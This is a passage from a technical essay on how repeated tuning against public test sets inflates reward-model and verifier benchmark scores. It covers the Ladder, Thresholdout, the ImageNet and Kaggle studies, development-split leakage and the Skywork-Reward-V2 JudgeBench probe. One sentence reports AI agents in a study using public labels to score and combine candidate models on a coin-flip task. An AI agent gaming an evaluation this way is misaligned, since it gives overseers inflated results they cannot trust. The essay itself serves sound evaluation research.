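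*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* shows the difference with a simulation. The researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was larger than its standard deviation in both. She then combined the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations into one classifier and measured its accuracy on the same held-out set.

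The classifier scored over 63%, although no classifier can be expected to beat 50% on coin flips. With 10,000 examples the standard error is half a point, so the score was about 26 standard errors too high. The best of 10,000 random classifiers would be expected to score only about 52%. By checking attributes on the held-out set, the analyst selected those that happened to fit its labels, and the final classifier combined 500 of these small chance correlations.

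### Combining guesses that got lucky

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an even simpler demonstration, in which the developer has no data at all. Suppose the labels of the earlier hypothetical benchmark of 500 pairs of computer programs are secret. The developer can submit a list of 500 answers and see what share is correct.

She flips a coin for every pair, submits the resulting list, and repeats this 400 times. The standard error of each score is 2.2 points. About 200 of the lists will score above 50%, and those will average about 51.8%. She throws the others away. On any given pair, each remaining list now has about a 51.8% chance of holding the right answer, so she takes a majority vote of the 200 lists on every pair. A tiny advantage repeated 200 times becomes a large one, and the vote gets about 69% of the pairs right. In general, with $k$ lists and $n$ pairs, its accuracy is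 roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(0.56\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

| Coin-flip lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the lists above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 54% |
| 100 | 56% | 60% |
| 400 | 57% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 79% |

On 500 new pairs, the vote would be right half the time. Blum and Hardt ran the procedure on 12,000 random labels and used 4,000 of them to compute the public score. That score rose steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

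A developer may do something similar to submitting coin flips without meaning to. If she keeps each change to the training data that raised the test score by half a point, then trains on all the changes together, she is combining many small pieces of luck. She does the same if she averages the scores from every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) that beat the baseline. The AI agents that Prasad and colleagues tested on the coin-flip task did this openly, often using the public labels to score candidate models or to search for combinations of models.

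### Limiting what a leaderboard gives away

Both demonstrations depend on the developer getting an exact score every time she asks, so one remedy is to give her less information. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* proposes a program called Thresholdout, which compares a model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy, and the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added and counts the mismatch against a fixed limit. The number of models she can check grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of detected mismatches stays below roughly the square of that size. In the simulation with 10,000 attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When the researchers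 made 20 of the attributes slightly predictive, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

Blum and Hardt designed their Ladder for competitions, where participants submit answers to a host who keeps the labels. The host chooses a step size, say one point. When a team submits a model, the Ladder compares its score with the team's best published score. If the new score is more than one point higher, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A team whose submissions score 70.3, 70.9, 69.8 and 72.2 sees 70, 70, 70 and 72, and does not learn that the second scored slightly higher than the first and the third slightly lower.

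This defeats the majority vote because most submissions produce no news. Scores run from 0 to 100, so with a step of one point a team can see at most about 100 improvements however often it submits, and the host's replies can reveal only a limited amount about the labels. From this, Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step size the published best score is, with high probability, within

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

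of the true accuracy of the best model so far, for any $k$ submissions and any strategy. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. The guarantee covers only the best score at each point, and a submission that fails to improve on it gets no estimate of its own.

This worst-case guarantee means little for a small test. With 1,865 items and 100 submissions, the expression in brackets comes to 19 points before it is multiplied by the unstated constant. The Ladder does better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Blum and Hardt wrote a version that sets its own step size by testing whether an improvement is larger than the noise, then attacked it with a majority vote adapted to exploit it. The resulting bias was no larger than expected from the luckiest of the random lists. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest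 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and the ranking hardly changed.

Each team has its own Ladder, so anyone with several accounts can get around its limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Developers who copy whatever scored well in each other's papers are in a similar position to one person with many accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead, so that it doesn't matter who made each submission.

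Neither program can protect RewardBench or RewardBench 2 in their current form, because anyone can download the labels and compute exact scores as often as they like.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

If adaptive overfitting were as bad in practice as in these demonstrations, the most heavily used machine-learning benchmarks would already be worthless. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of them, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran about a decade's worth of models on them. ImageNet is similar to a public preference benchmark because most researchers had both tuned their models and reported their scores on its public validation set.

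Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into an adaptivity gap from tuning to the old test set, a distribution gap if the new images are harder, and sampling error, which was too small to explain the drops. To tell the first two apart, they compared older models with newer ones. If adaptive overfitting were the cause, the newer models' advantage should have shrunk on the new test, because they had benefited from more years of tuning on the same images.

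The accuracy gaps between models were wider on the new test sets than on the old ones. Each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 to 1.7 points. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the top-scoring model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues also built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, differing in how readily human workers had matched each photograph to its label. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions, so a small difference in how people selected the images could account for the whole drop from the old set to the new one.

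The study doesn't rule out some overfitting. Recht and colleagues note that it would not have detected a loss that affected all models about equally. A harder test can also widen the gaps between models, which could hide a small amount of luck in the scores used to select the newest ones.

Kaggle contests avoid the problem of harder images because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose score participants see during the contest, and a private part that decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points and was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues attribute to splits that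 were not truly random or to very small test sets.

They found more signs of overfitting among the top 10% of submissions, where selection should matter most. In most of the contests they examined closely, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce. The gaps were still small, about one point of accuracy or less, and they conclude that overfitting did not invalidate the contests' results.

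### Does the good news carry over to preference tests?

Test-set size partly explains these results. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy score of 75.6% has a standard error of 0.19 points. Mania and colleagues calculate that, by the ordinary method, researchers could test 257,397 models with that accuracy, chosen in advance, and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the truth. Taking the models' similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. On RewardBench 2, by contrast, a single model's overall score will be off by more than one point over a third of the time.

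Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting. Of the preference benchmarks described earlier, RMB and the human votes in PPE exceed that number, while RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench fall well short. The Kaggle contests closest in size to these three were among those the researchers set aside as outliers, including one with a public test set of 90 examples. Setting them aside was reasonable for the researchers' question, but it means their reassuring conclusion is based mainly on large tests.

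An effect that is negligible on a large test may matter on a small one, so a gap measured in points on Kaggle can't be carried over directly to RewardBench 2. In one of the Kaggle contests, in which participants predicted insurance purchases, the top submissions scored about one point higher on the public part of the test set than on the private part. The public part had 59,657 examples, so one point was about five standard errors. On RewardBench 2's overall score, five standard errors would be 5.5 points. The gap there is unlikely to be quite that large, because the contest had 24,532 submissions and few developers will test that many reward models.

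Mania and colleagues cite evidence that adaptive overfitting is harder when a test question has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while a preference pair has two possible answers and most RewardBench 2 items have four.

Another explanation is that researchers use a test set much as they would under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt point out that a developer who checks only whether her new model clearly beats the old one is in effect simulating their algorithm. This seems less likely with a reward-model benchmark, because the standard results are broken down by domain and developers can read the items. A developer who sees a weak score in Math can look at the 60 or so items her model got wrong and look for similar training data. She then learns much more from the test than she would from one overall score.

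Similarity between models probably carries over, at least for reward models that share a base model or training data. The compute needed for training also offers some protection. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours for each pass over the data with an 8-billion-parameter model, which discourages trying hundreds of them. But extra checkpoints from the same run take almost no additional compute, and scoring one on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. A new prompt for a language-model judge requires no training. I therefore expect selection to add a point or two to a typical overall score on RewardBench 2, and more to scores in its small domains, but I estimated this from the formulas and did not measure it.

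### Selection in RewardBench 2's own results

The paper that introduced RewardBench 2 discloses several routine examples of this kind of selection. For example, Malik and colleagues tested language-model judges with two kinds of prompt, one asking for the best of the four answers and the other asking for a separate rating of each. They published each judge's better result to give the judges the best chance, while ordinary reward models had only one attempt.

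If the two prompts were equally good and their errors independent, picking the higher-scoring one would add 0.56 standard errors on average, or about 0.6 points. The real figure is probably smaller, because the same judge will make many of the same mistakes under both prompts. Still, in the earlier version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads the table as a judge with 77.2, against 76.7 for the best ordinary reward model, and selection alone could account for that half-point lead. If one prompt does suit Gemini better, using it is fair, but the size of the advantage should be measured on items not used to choose the prompt.

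The paper also reports the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, choosing among different hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) and seeds. An appendix lists the runs behind one of these results, the score of 63.5 for the base model Tulu 3 8B SFT trained on the Tulu data. The nine runs used three learning rates and one, two or three passes over the data, and scored from 49.8 to 63.5. Most of that range must reflect real differences, because it is more than ten standard errors wide. The top three runs scored 63.5, 61.9 and 60.1, close enough that luck could have helped decide among them.

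The appendix also shows that the researchers dropped three passes from their later experiments after seeing that three rarely gave better benchmark scores than two. This adaptive choice was a sensible way to save computing time, but it meant that the test set influenced which models they trained next.

Scores vary even between runs with the same listed settings. Two reward models built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, with the same data, learning rate and number of passes, scored 60.0 and 59.1, and two built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.9 and 71.9. Differences of that size imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs, so the best of five runs would score about one point above a typical one. This is a rough estimate from only two pairs, and some of the difference between runs may reflect real differences in model quality.

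Some of the paper's conclusions would easily hold if the scores were corrected by a point or two. Training on the Skywork and Tulu data together beat the better of the two datasets alone for all five smaller base models, by between 1.5 and 8.8 points. Luck might explain the smallest gain but is unlikely to explain all five. The finer comparisons are less certain. The researchers suggest that differences between reward models built on successive stages of Tulu 3 match the abilities of those base models. One such difference is a rise in Math from 57.9 to 62.8, or nine of the 183 items. The researchers had picked the model behind each of those scores as the best of several by its overall score on the same benchmark.

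The same kind of selection affects the reinforcement-learning results, which use a different set of tests. For each of their 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint of the trained policy across various settings. The best policy averaged 60.7 on the nine tasks, and they note that it outperforms the comparable DPO model, which scored 60.3. Because that policy was chosen from so many candidates, its 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that its training method is better.

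## Tuning a verifier on a public development split

A trained verifier still needs a few settings, such as an acceptance threshold, a judge's prompt or the weights for combining several verifiers. Developers usually try some options on labelled answers and keep whatever works best. Public benchmarks are a convenient source of these answers, so test information can leak in at this stage even if the training data contained none.

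### What developers fit after training

| Setting | What the labels do | Room for luck |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold | Fix one number | Small |
| Number of samples in best-of-N | Pick one of a few similar values | Small |
| Checkpoint | Pick one of several similar models | Small to moderate |
| Weights of combined verifiers | Fix one number per verifier | Grows with the number of verifiers |
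| Wording of a judge's prompt | Pick among any number of wordings | Large |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Go straight into the prompt | Large |

A threshold can absorb very little information. Suppose a verifier scores 500 answers, half of them correct. Sorted by score, the answers leave only 501 places for the threshold, and moving it by one place changes the verdict on a single answer. Neighbouring thresholds therefore make nearly all the same mistakes, and trying a thousand of them gives few separate chances of a lucky score. In the worst case the scores are pure noise, so that every threshold has a true accuracy of 50%. The expected accuracy of the best threshold on $n$ answers is then about

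$$0.5 + \frac{0.63}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 500 answers, that is 2.8 points too high. Picking the best of six equally bad prompts with independent errors would inflate the score by about as much. Searching for the threshold more finely doesn't add to the inflation. If the verifier works, accuracy falls on both sides of the best threshold, so fewer thresholds could plausibly score highest and the inflation is smaller.

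Prompts have no such limit, because two wordings can lead a judge to different verdicts on any of the answers. The developer may also read the judge's mistakes and change the prompt to fix them. Suppose the judge missed the bug in the median program from earlier, so she adds "check lists with an even number of entries" to the prompt. The judge now gets that pair right, but the new line will help with few other programs. If she instead pastes the pair into the prompt as a worked example and leaves it in the test, the prompt contains the answer to a test item, even though the judge was never trained on it.

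A weighted sum of 33 verifiers' scores with one threshold has 34 adjustable numbers, enough to reproduce almost any labels on 34 answers, even random ones. Overfitting is therefore a concern with ten labelled questions, but it hardly matters with thousands. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) warns that logistic regression, a standard way to fit such weights, can go wrong when the development set is very small, and that picking the single best verifier has the same weakness. Overfitting lowers a developer's test score if the test questions are separate, but raises it if she fits the weights on the test questions themselves.

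### Reported items, development splits and new data

How far a tuned verifier's score can be trusted depends on where the tuning and test labels came from. If a developer tunes on the same items she reports a score for, the score is inflated to the extent that the tuned setting fits chance patterns in those items. If she tunes on a separate development split of the same benchmark, the test score is a fair estimate of how the verifier does on similar items. She needs independently collected data to measure how it does on other kinds of items.

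ProcessBench, the benchmark of step-by-step mathematics solutions, has no development split, so for process verifiers that score each step, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the benchmark's GSM8K problems and applied it to all four sources. Only the GSM8K score is therefore measured on the same problems used for tuning. Fitting a separate threshold for each source raised the scores only marginally, as one would expect, because a single threshold can fit little of the noise in the data.

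*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also tunes on the GSM8K problems, but for several of its models it chooses both the threshold and the method of turning scores into verdicts. It still includes GSM8K in its average over the four sources, so if tuning raised the GSM8K score by 2 points, the average would rise by half a point. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tunes on the MATH problems instead. *FreePRM* (2025) plots F1 against the threshold and finds the highest F1 at 0.9, apparently on the same items it uses for its reported scores. All these scores are called ProcessBench F1, so a reader who compares them may be comparing a tuned score with an untuned one.

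*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, avoids the problem by providing a separate development set for each domain, which researchers use to fit each verifier's threshold. This is legitimate, but users still don't know what threshold to set in a domain the benchmark doesn't cover.

Even in a familiar domain, the best threshold depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. In ProcessBench, half the solutions have the right final answer. If 90% of the solutions in an application are correct, a verifier tuned for accuracy on an even mix will reject too many of them. This problem doesn't involve leakage, and a clean test split with the same mix would not reveal it.

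### When one question has many answers

A development split can also overlap with the test split without sharing a single answer. Suppose a benchmark has 32 answers to each question, as Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) does, and a developer sets aside a random 10% of the answers for development. The share of questions with at least one answer in the development data is

$$1 - 0.9^{32} = 0.966$$

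or about 97%. On average, each question has three answers in the development data and 29 in the test data.

A verifier that has memorized the final result of one correct answer can use it to grade the other answers to that question. For a question with 16 correct answers, the chance that at least one is in the development data is 81%. With 4 correct answers, the usual minimum in PPE, the chance is 34%.

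This mistake has little effect on a single threshold, which can't store the answers to hundreds of questions. It matters more for a verifier with millions of adjustable parameters, which can. It also matters more for a judge whose prompt includes the most similar solved examples from the development data, because the most similar example will nearly always be another answer to the same question.

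The remedy is to draw 10% of the questions and keep all the answers to each question on the same side of the split. The developer first has to look for repeated questions, such as those in PPE or the programming problems that appear in six languages in RewardBench. A random 10% of RewardBench's code pairs would include at least one version of 47% of the problems. Problems that differ only in names and numbers, like the pairs that Yang and colleagues found in GSM8K, should also stay together.

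When a split is made by question, both sides still contain questions from the same sources. To show that a verifier works on new sources, the developer has to hold out a whole source, for example by tuning on four of PPE's five tests and measuring accuracy on GPQA. She can then repeat this, holding out each test in turn. Five results are too few to estimate well how much accuracy varies between sources, but they are more relevant to the claim than thousands of answers from sources she tuned on.

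### The MATH problems in PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) divided its data by question but changed the well-known split of the MATH dataset, which had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. While collecting the human step labels that became PRM800K, the researchers found they were labelling several solutions to the same training problems and worried about overfitting to those problems. They moved 4,500 test problems into the training data and kept 500, chosen at random, for testing. The resulting training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

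This was sound for their own results, since none of the 500 problems was in PRM800K's training set. But anyone who later trains on PRM800K, as *OpenR* (2024) does for its verifier Math-psa, has trained on 90% of the original MATH test set and can use only the remaining 500 problems as a clean test.

The same caution applies to benchmarks that reuse MATH test problems, such as ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues trained a model on PRM800K, and if ProcessBench's MATH problems are a representative sample of the original test set, about 90% of them were in that model's training data, though with different solutions. The model's results on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are better evidence of how well it handles new problems.

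The other consequence is that many researchers now rely on the same 500 problems, usually called MATH-500. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, for example, uses them for best-of-N tests. Lightman and colleagues' best reported score, 78.2%, has a standard error of 1.8 points on 500 problems, so it doesn't take much tuning on them before luck becomes comparable to real differences.

Lightman and colleagues made one such choice themselves when they decided how to combine their verifier's step scores into one score per solution. They could multiply the step scores or take the lowest, and could count steps labelled "neutral" as good or bad. The four combinations scored between 77.4% and 78.2% on the test problems, and the researchers kept the best. That range is four problems, so choosing the best added a few tenths of a point at most.

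*The Weakest Link Tells It All* later adopted the multiplication rule for some of its verifiers, citing this earlier work, and tested them on the same 500 problems. A team that tunes nothing can thus still adopt a published setting that another team fitted to the same test set. The effect here is negligible, but a more flexible setting, such as a long prompt for a judge model, could carry over more information about the test set.

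Lightman and colleagues also tested on questions from school science and mathematics exams that came out after they compiled the base model's training data. Their process verifier picked a correct answer on 72.9% of these, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. (The text gives 224 questions, but the table's counts add up to 234.) The process verifier's advantage on MATH therefore can't be due mainly to choices fitted to the 500 problems.

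### Combining weak verifiers with a few labels

To weight a group of verifiers well, you need to know how accurate each one is, and measuring that normally takes many labels. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a method that needs only a few. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct answers each question 100 times, 33 reward models and judges assess every answer, and Weaver selects the answer it rates most likely to be correct.

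Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Assume that half the answers are correct, that each verifier is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, and that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If verifiers $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$, the probability $A_{ij}$ that they agree satisfies

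$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2a_1 - 1)^2 = 0.64$, so verifier 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for verifier 2 and 70% for verifier 3, without any labels. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method must assume that most verifiers are better than chance. It also overestimates the accuracy of verifiers that agree because they have the same faults, as two reward models with the same base model might.

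Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the labels to estimate the overall share of correct answers and to set the thresholds that turn scores into yes-or-no verdicts. Agreement between verifiers can't provide either one. Weaver also uses the estimated share to identify and drop verifiers that return yes, or no, too often.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the labelled questions count towards the reported score. Its main text defines them as 1% of the test set, about five to ten questions, and defines the success rate as an average over every test question, so by these definitions the score includes them. An appendix instead describes them as coming from "benchmark development sets", which would make them separate from the test set.

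Even if the labelled questions were scored, they make up only 1% of the total and could raise the score by at most one point. Weaver averages 87.7% on four tests, 15.5 points above majority voting, so they can't explain most of that gap. Its lead over OpenAI's o3-mini, which answered each question once, is only one point. The labelled questions could account for all of that lead, but the few labels were used only to set a share and some thresholds, so they are very unlikely to have turned all of those questions from wrong to right.

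A better test of leakage is what happens with more labels. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues varied the number of labels used to estimate the share of correct answers, Weaver averaged 84.5% with labels for 1% of the test set and 87.5% with 5%. With labels for the entire test set, it still averaged 87.5%. If the labels were giving away answers to particular questions, revealing all of them should have raised the score further. (The main result of 87.7% is closer to the 5% figure than to the 1% figure, so this part of the method may need more labels than the main text suggests.)

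Fitting the weights to labels uses much more information. When the researchers did this with every test label, the best weighted combination beat equal weights by up to 11.2 points. They call these results "oracle" because they tuned on the same items they reported results for. With labels for only 1% of the questions, accuracy fell by an average of 20.1%. In a separate comparison of ways to set thresholds, they split the data by question, as such an experiment requires, training on a random subset of problems and testing on the rest.

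Scores also rose as the researchers fitted more thresholds. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%. Grouping questions by difficulty and searching 19 possible thresholds for each group raised this to 74.8%, and using a separate threshold for each reward model raised it to 77.0%. With the larger models, the same steps raised the average from 87.7% to 88.7% and then to 89.0%. The researchers chose the thresholds on held-out labels, but they grouped the questions by the true share of correct answers, which a user would not know for a new question. These gains show what might be possible with that knowledge, but Weaver could not be expected to achieve them in ordinary use.

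The official 1% also excludes any labels used to guide a method's design. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report four strategies for dropping poor verifiers, with averages from 79.4% to 85.2%. The best strategy varies by test, and a developer who picked the best one for each test would average 87.4%, 2.2 points more than the best single strategy. Weaver uses a fixed rule to choose the strategy, based on the share of correct answers. But anyone who compares designs by their test scores is using all the test labels, even if the method itself receives only a few. The same would apply to a method that needs no labels, such as the one in *FUSE* (2026).

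Weaver also uses the verifiers' scores on all the test questions before it sets the weights. This reveals no labels, but the reported results therefore apply to someone with a batch of questions to answer. Someone with a single question would need weights from earlier questions, which might suit it less well.

### Validation splits as test sets

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately took the test answers for their benchmark, MRMBench, from the original validation splits of two public datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF covers harmlessness, and HelpSteer covers five other qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. The researchers freeze a reward model, train a small classifier on its internal representation of each answer to predict the human rating, and test the classifier on about 1,000 answers per quality. They reason that developers typically leave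 validation data out of training, which reduces the risk of contamination "to some extent". That protection may be weaker if developers tune on the validation splits.

The argument is right about training, but developers keep validation data out of training so they can use it to make choices. A developer who trained a reward model on HelpSteer may well have used its validation split to pick a learning rate or a checkpoint. Huo and colleagues use validation data this way themselves. They choose each classifier's learning rate from three values by validation accuracy, and when they train language models with PPO, they check the model every 200 steps and keep the checkpoint with the best reward on validation data.

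Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a public split inflates results far less than training on the split. Picking the best of ten checkpoints by accuracy on 1,038 answers would add about 2 points if accuracy is near 70% and the checkpoints' errors are independent. The true figure is probably lower, because real checkpoints are much alike and MRMBench's classifier measures something slightly different from what the developer tuned. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, repeated training on reworded test questions added about 31 points on MMLU. A validation split is therefore a better choice than data that many reward models have trained on, but it is less safe than a test split that developers have neither trained on nor consulted.

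Tuning is also harder to detect than contamination. A search of the training data can find copied test items, but tuning on a validation split leaves no trace there. Huo and colleagues sensibly try to exclude reward models known to have trained on similar datasets, but this won't catch a model whose developer used the validation split only to choose among checkpoints, unless the developer reports it.

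## Testing whether a higher score is a real gain

Outsiders who doubt a benchmark score usually can't see the training data or find out how many checkpoints the developer tried. But if they can download the reward model, they can test it on altered or new items, or use it in practice, and check whether it still outperforms other models.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
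| Changing the public items | The score depends on a detail that should not matter | Whether the model saw the items in training or is easily upset by any change |
| Scoring new items | The lead extends beyond the public items | Whether a fall means that old scores were inflated or that the new items are harder |
| Measuring results in use | The reward model helps in that setting | Why a high-scoring model fails to help |

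### Making the remembered answer wrong

Some changes to a test item make a memorized label wrong. Suppose the faulty program in the earlier hypothetical pair of median programs returns the upper of the two middle values when the list has an even number of entries. If the tester rewrites the request to ask for exactly that, the faulty program becomes the right answer, but a reward model that has memorized the pair will still prefer the other one.

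Suppose a model has memorized a share $m$ of the pairs and gets each of the rest right with probability $a$. Its accuracy on the original pairs is $m + (1-m)a$. On the reversed pairs it is $(1-m)a$, because every memorized label is wrong. The gap between the two scores is therefore $m$. With $m$ at 20% and $a$ at 70%, the scores are 76% and 56%.

This works only if $a$ is the same for both versions, and it may not be. A model that gives little weight to the details of the request will keep scoring the ordinary median program higher, even if it has never seen the pair. The tester can check for this by writing new pairs and reversing them in the same way. If the gap is 20 points on the public pairs and 12 on the new ones, exposure to the public pairs could explain about 8 points of the gap.

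Reversed items take care to write, so testers more often change items in ways that keep the right answer the same. The best-known example involves a family of reward models from Skywork AI, whose earlier 80K dataset overlapped with RewardBench.

### The Skywork-Reward-V2 scores

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Annotators labelled a "gold" set under detailed rules, with help from search engines and language models. Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, found the gold pairs it got wrong, had language models label similar pairs, and trained again. Reward models and language models then sorted the tens of millions of remaining pairs without further human labelling.

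The team kept 26 million pairs and trained most of the models on them. For an experimental version, the 40M model, the team added some of the 14 million discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The table compares the two largest Llama-based models with INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the earlier open reward model with the highest average.

| Benchmark | INF-ORM, 70B | V2, 8B | V2 40M, 8B |
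|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 64.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 64.4 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 70.5 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 73.8 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

During the eight rounds, Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on the gold pairs, so they did not keep a checkpoint because of a lucky score on a public benchmark. They also used the gold pairs to decide which data to add next. The pairs were a sound basis for these choices, but accuracy on them would therefore be a poor measure of the final model. The team also tracked the average score on six public benchmarks throughout. If those averages guided any later decisions about the data, the team was tuning on the benchmarks without training on them.

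RewardBench 2 was not among the six because it had not been released yet, so early design choices could not have been fitted to it. That makes its row the most useful in the table. The V2 8B model's error rate there is 15.9%, about a third lower than INF-ORM's 23.5%, and a large part of that improvement is probably real. The reductions on JudgeBench and PPE's human votes are about the same size. On RM-Bench, the error rate is 71% lower. That could reflect tuning, but RM-Bench mostly tests resistance to style, and the new data may have helped more with that than with other things.

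The score on PPE's human votes is also surprising because disagreement among the voters ought to keep scores low, and GPT-4o gets only 67.7%. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The best of these on PPE's votes scored 69.4% and was trained on a published collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, the same website that supplied PPE's. The 40M model scored ten points higher than this model. The gap would justify searching for PPE's votes in the training data, but it is weak evidence of leakage, because the language models that labelled the data scored 75.7% when the team combined their judgments. A model trained on their labels could approach that score without seeing any of the votes.

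### One instruction removed from JudgeBench

Zhilin Wang's *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (July 2025) argued that these results looked too good. The 40M model led on every benchmark, even though some of them hardly correlate with each other. It also did well on JudgeBench, whose hard reasoning questions should favour models that think at length, even though it produces its score in a single step. The Skywork team had not released its 40 million pairs. Wang is the first author of HelpSteer2, an open preference dataset, so he has an interest in how the field treats developers who keep their data private.

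That last surprise depends partly on how one averages the scores. Liu and colleagues give each of JudgeBench's four subjects equal weight, which puts o3-mini (high), a reasoning model, ahead of the 40M model by 86.2 to 83.4. Wang notes that the official method gives each pair equal weight, and by that count the 40M model gets 286 of 350 pairs right and o3-mini gets 283. Weighting subjects equally helps o3-mini because it got every coding pair right, and coding has only 42 pairs. The comparison also favours the reward model, since a judge such as o3-mini has to give consistent verdicts when the two answers swap places.

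Wang couldn't search the training data, so he changed the test. The questions for JudgeBench's 154 knowledge pairs include an instruction to write the chosen letter five times, which only helps the grading program. He deleted that instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the answers. The choice should still appear earlier in each answer, so a reward model that judges the content should score about the same as before.

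| Reward model | Before | After | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 40M, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5% | 66.9% | 21 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 9 |
| First series v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 9 |
| First series v0.1, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 8 or 9 |

(The percentages in the last row don't correspond to whole numbers of pairs, so one of them may contain a small error.)

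The v0.1 model is a useful control. Skywork released its training data in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench came out, so training on JudgeBench can't explain the model's loss of 8 or 9 pairs. Deleting the letters must make the task somewhat harder for any of these models, perhaps because the answer is easiest to find when it is written as five identical capitals. Compared with this control, the 40M model lost about 12 more pairs than expected, while the V2 model trained on 26 million pairs lost no more than expected, so the probe raises a question only about the 40M model.

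### How strong is the evidence?

Twelve pairs is a small number, and the margin of error depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction, which Wang does not report. If the 40M model lost 21 pairs and gained none, the standard error of its net loss is about 4 pairs. If it lost 31 and gained 10, the standard error is about 6. Its net loss was 14 pairs larger than that of the ordinary V2 model with the same base. That difference is about 2.8 standard errors if neither model gained any pairs, but only about 1.7 if each gained ten.

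Two teams running the same test can also get different results. For the unedited pairs, Liu and colleagues report scores that correspond to 123 right answers for the 40M model and 118 for the ordinary V2 model, while Wang found 124 and 115. Both teams used the same models and items, so the three-pair difference for V2 shows that small details of the setup matter.

Wang also chose this test after noticing the JudgeBench score, and he reports one edit to one part of one benchmark. Someone who looks for a weakness in the top-scoring model is more likely to find one by luck than someone who fixed the test in advance. The top scorer was also probably lucky on the original wording, and editing the text removes some of that luck.

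If the extra loss is real, it still has several possible causes:

- The training data could contain JudgeBench pairs, or close copies, with their labels.
- The data could contain other questions with the same instruction, so that the model learned to look for the repeated letters without learning any test answers.
- The 40M model could know more of the answers than the others do. A model that knows the answer is K can use "KKKKK" to pick the right response at once, and it has more to lose when the string disappears.

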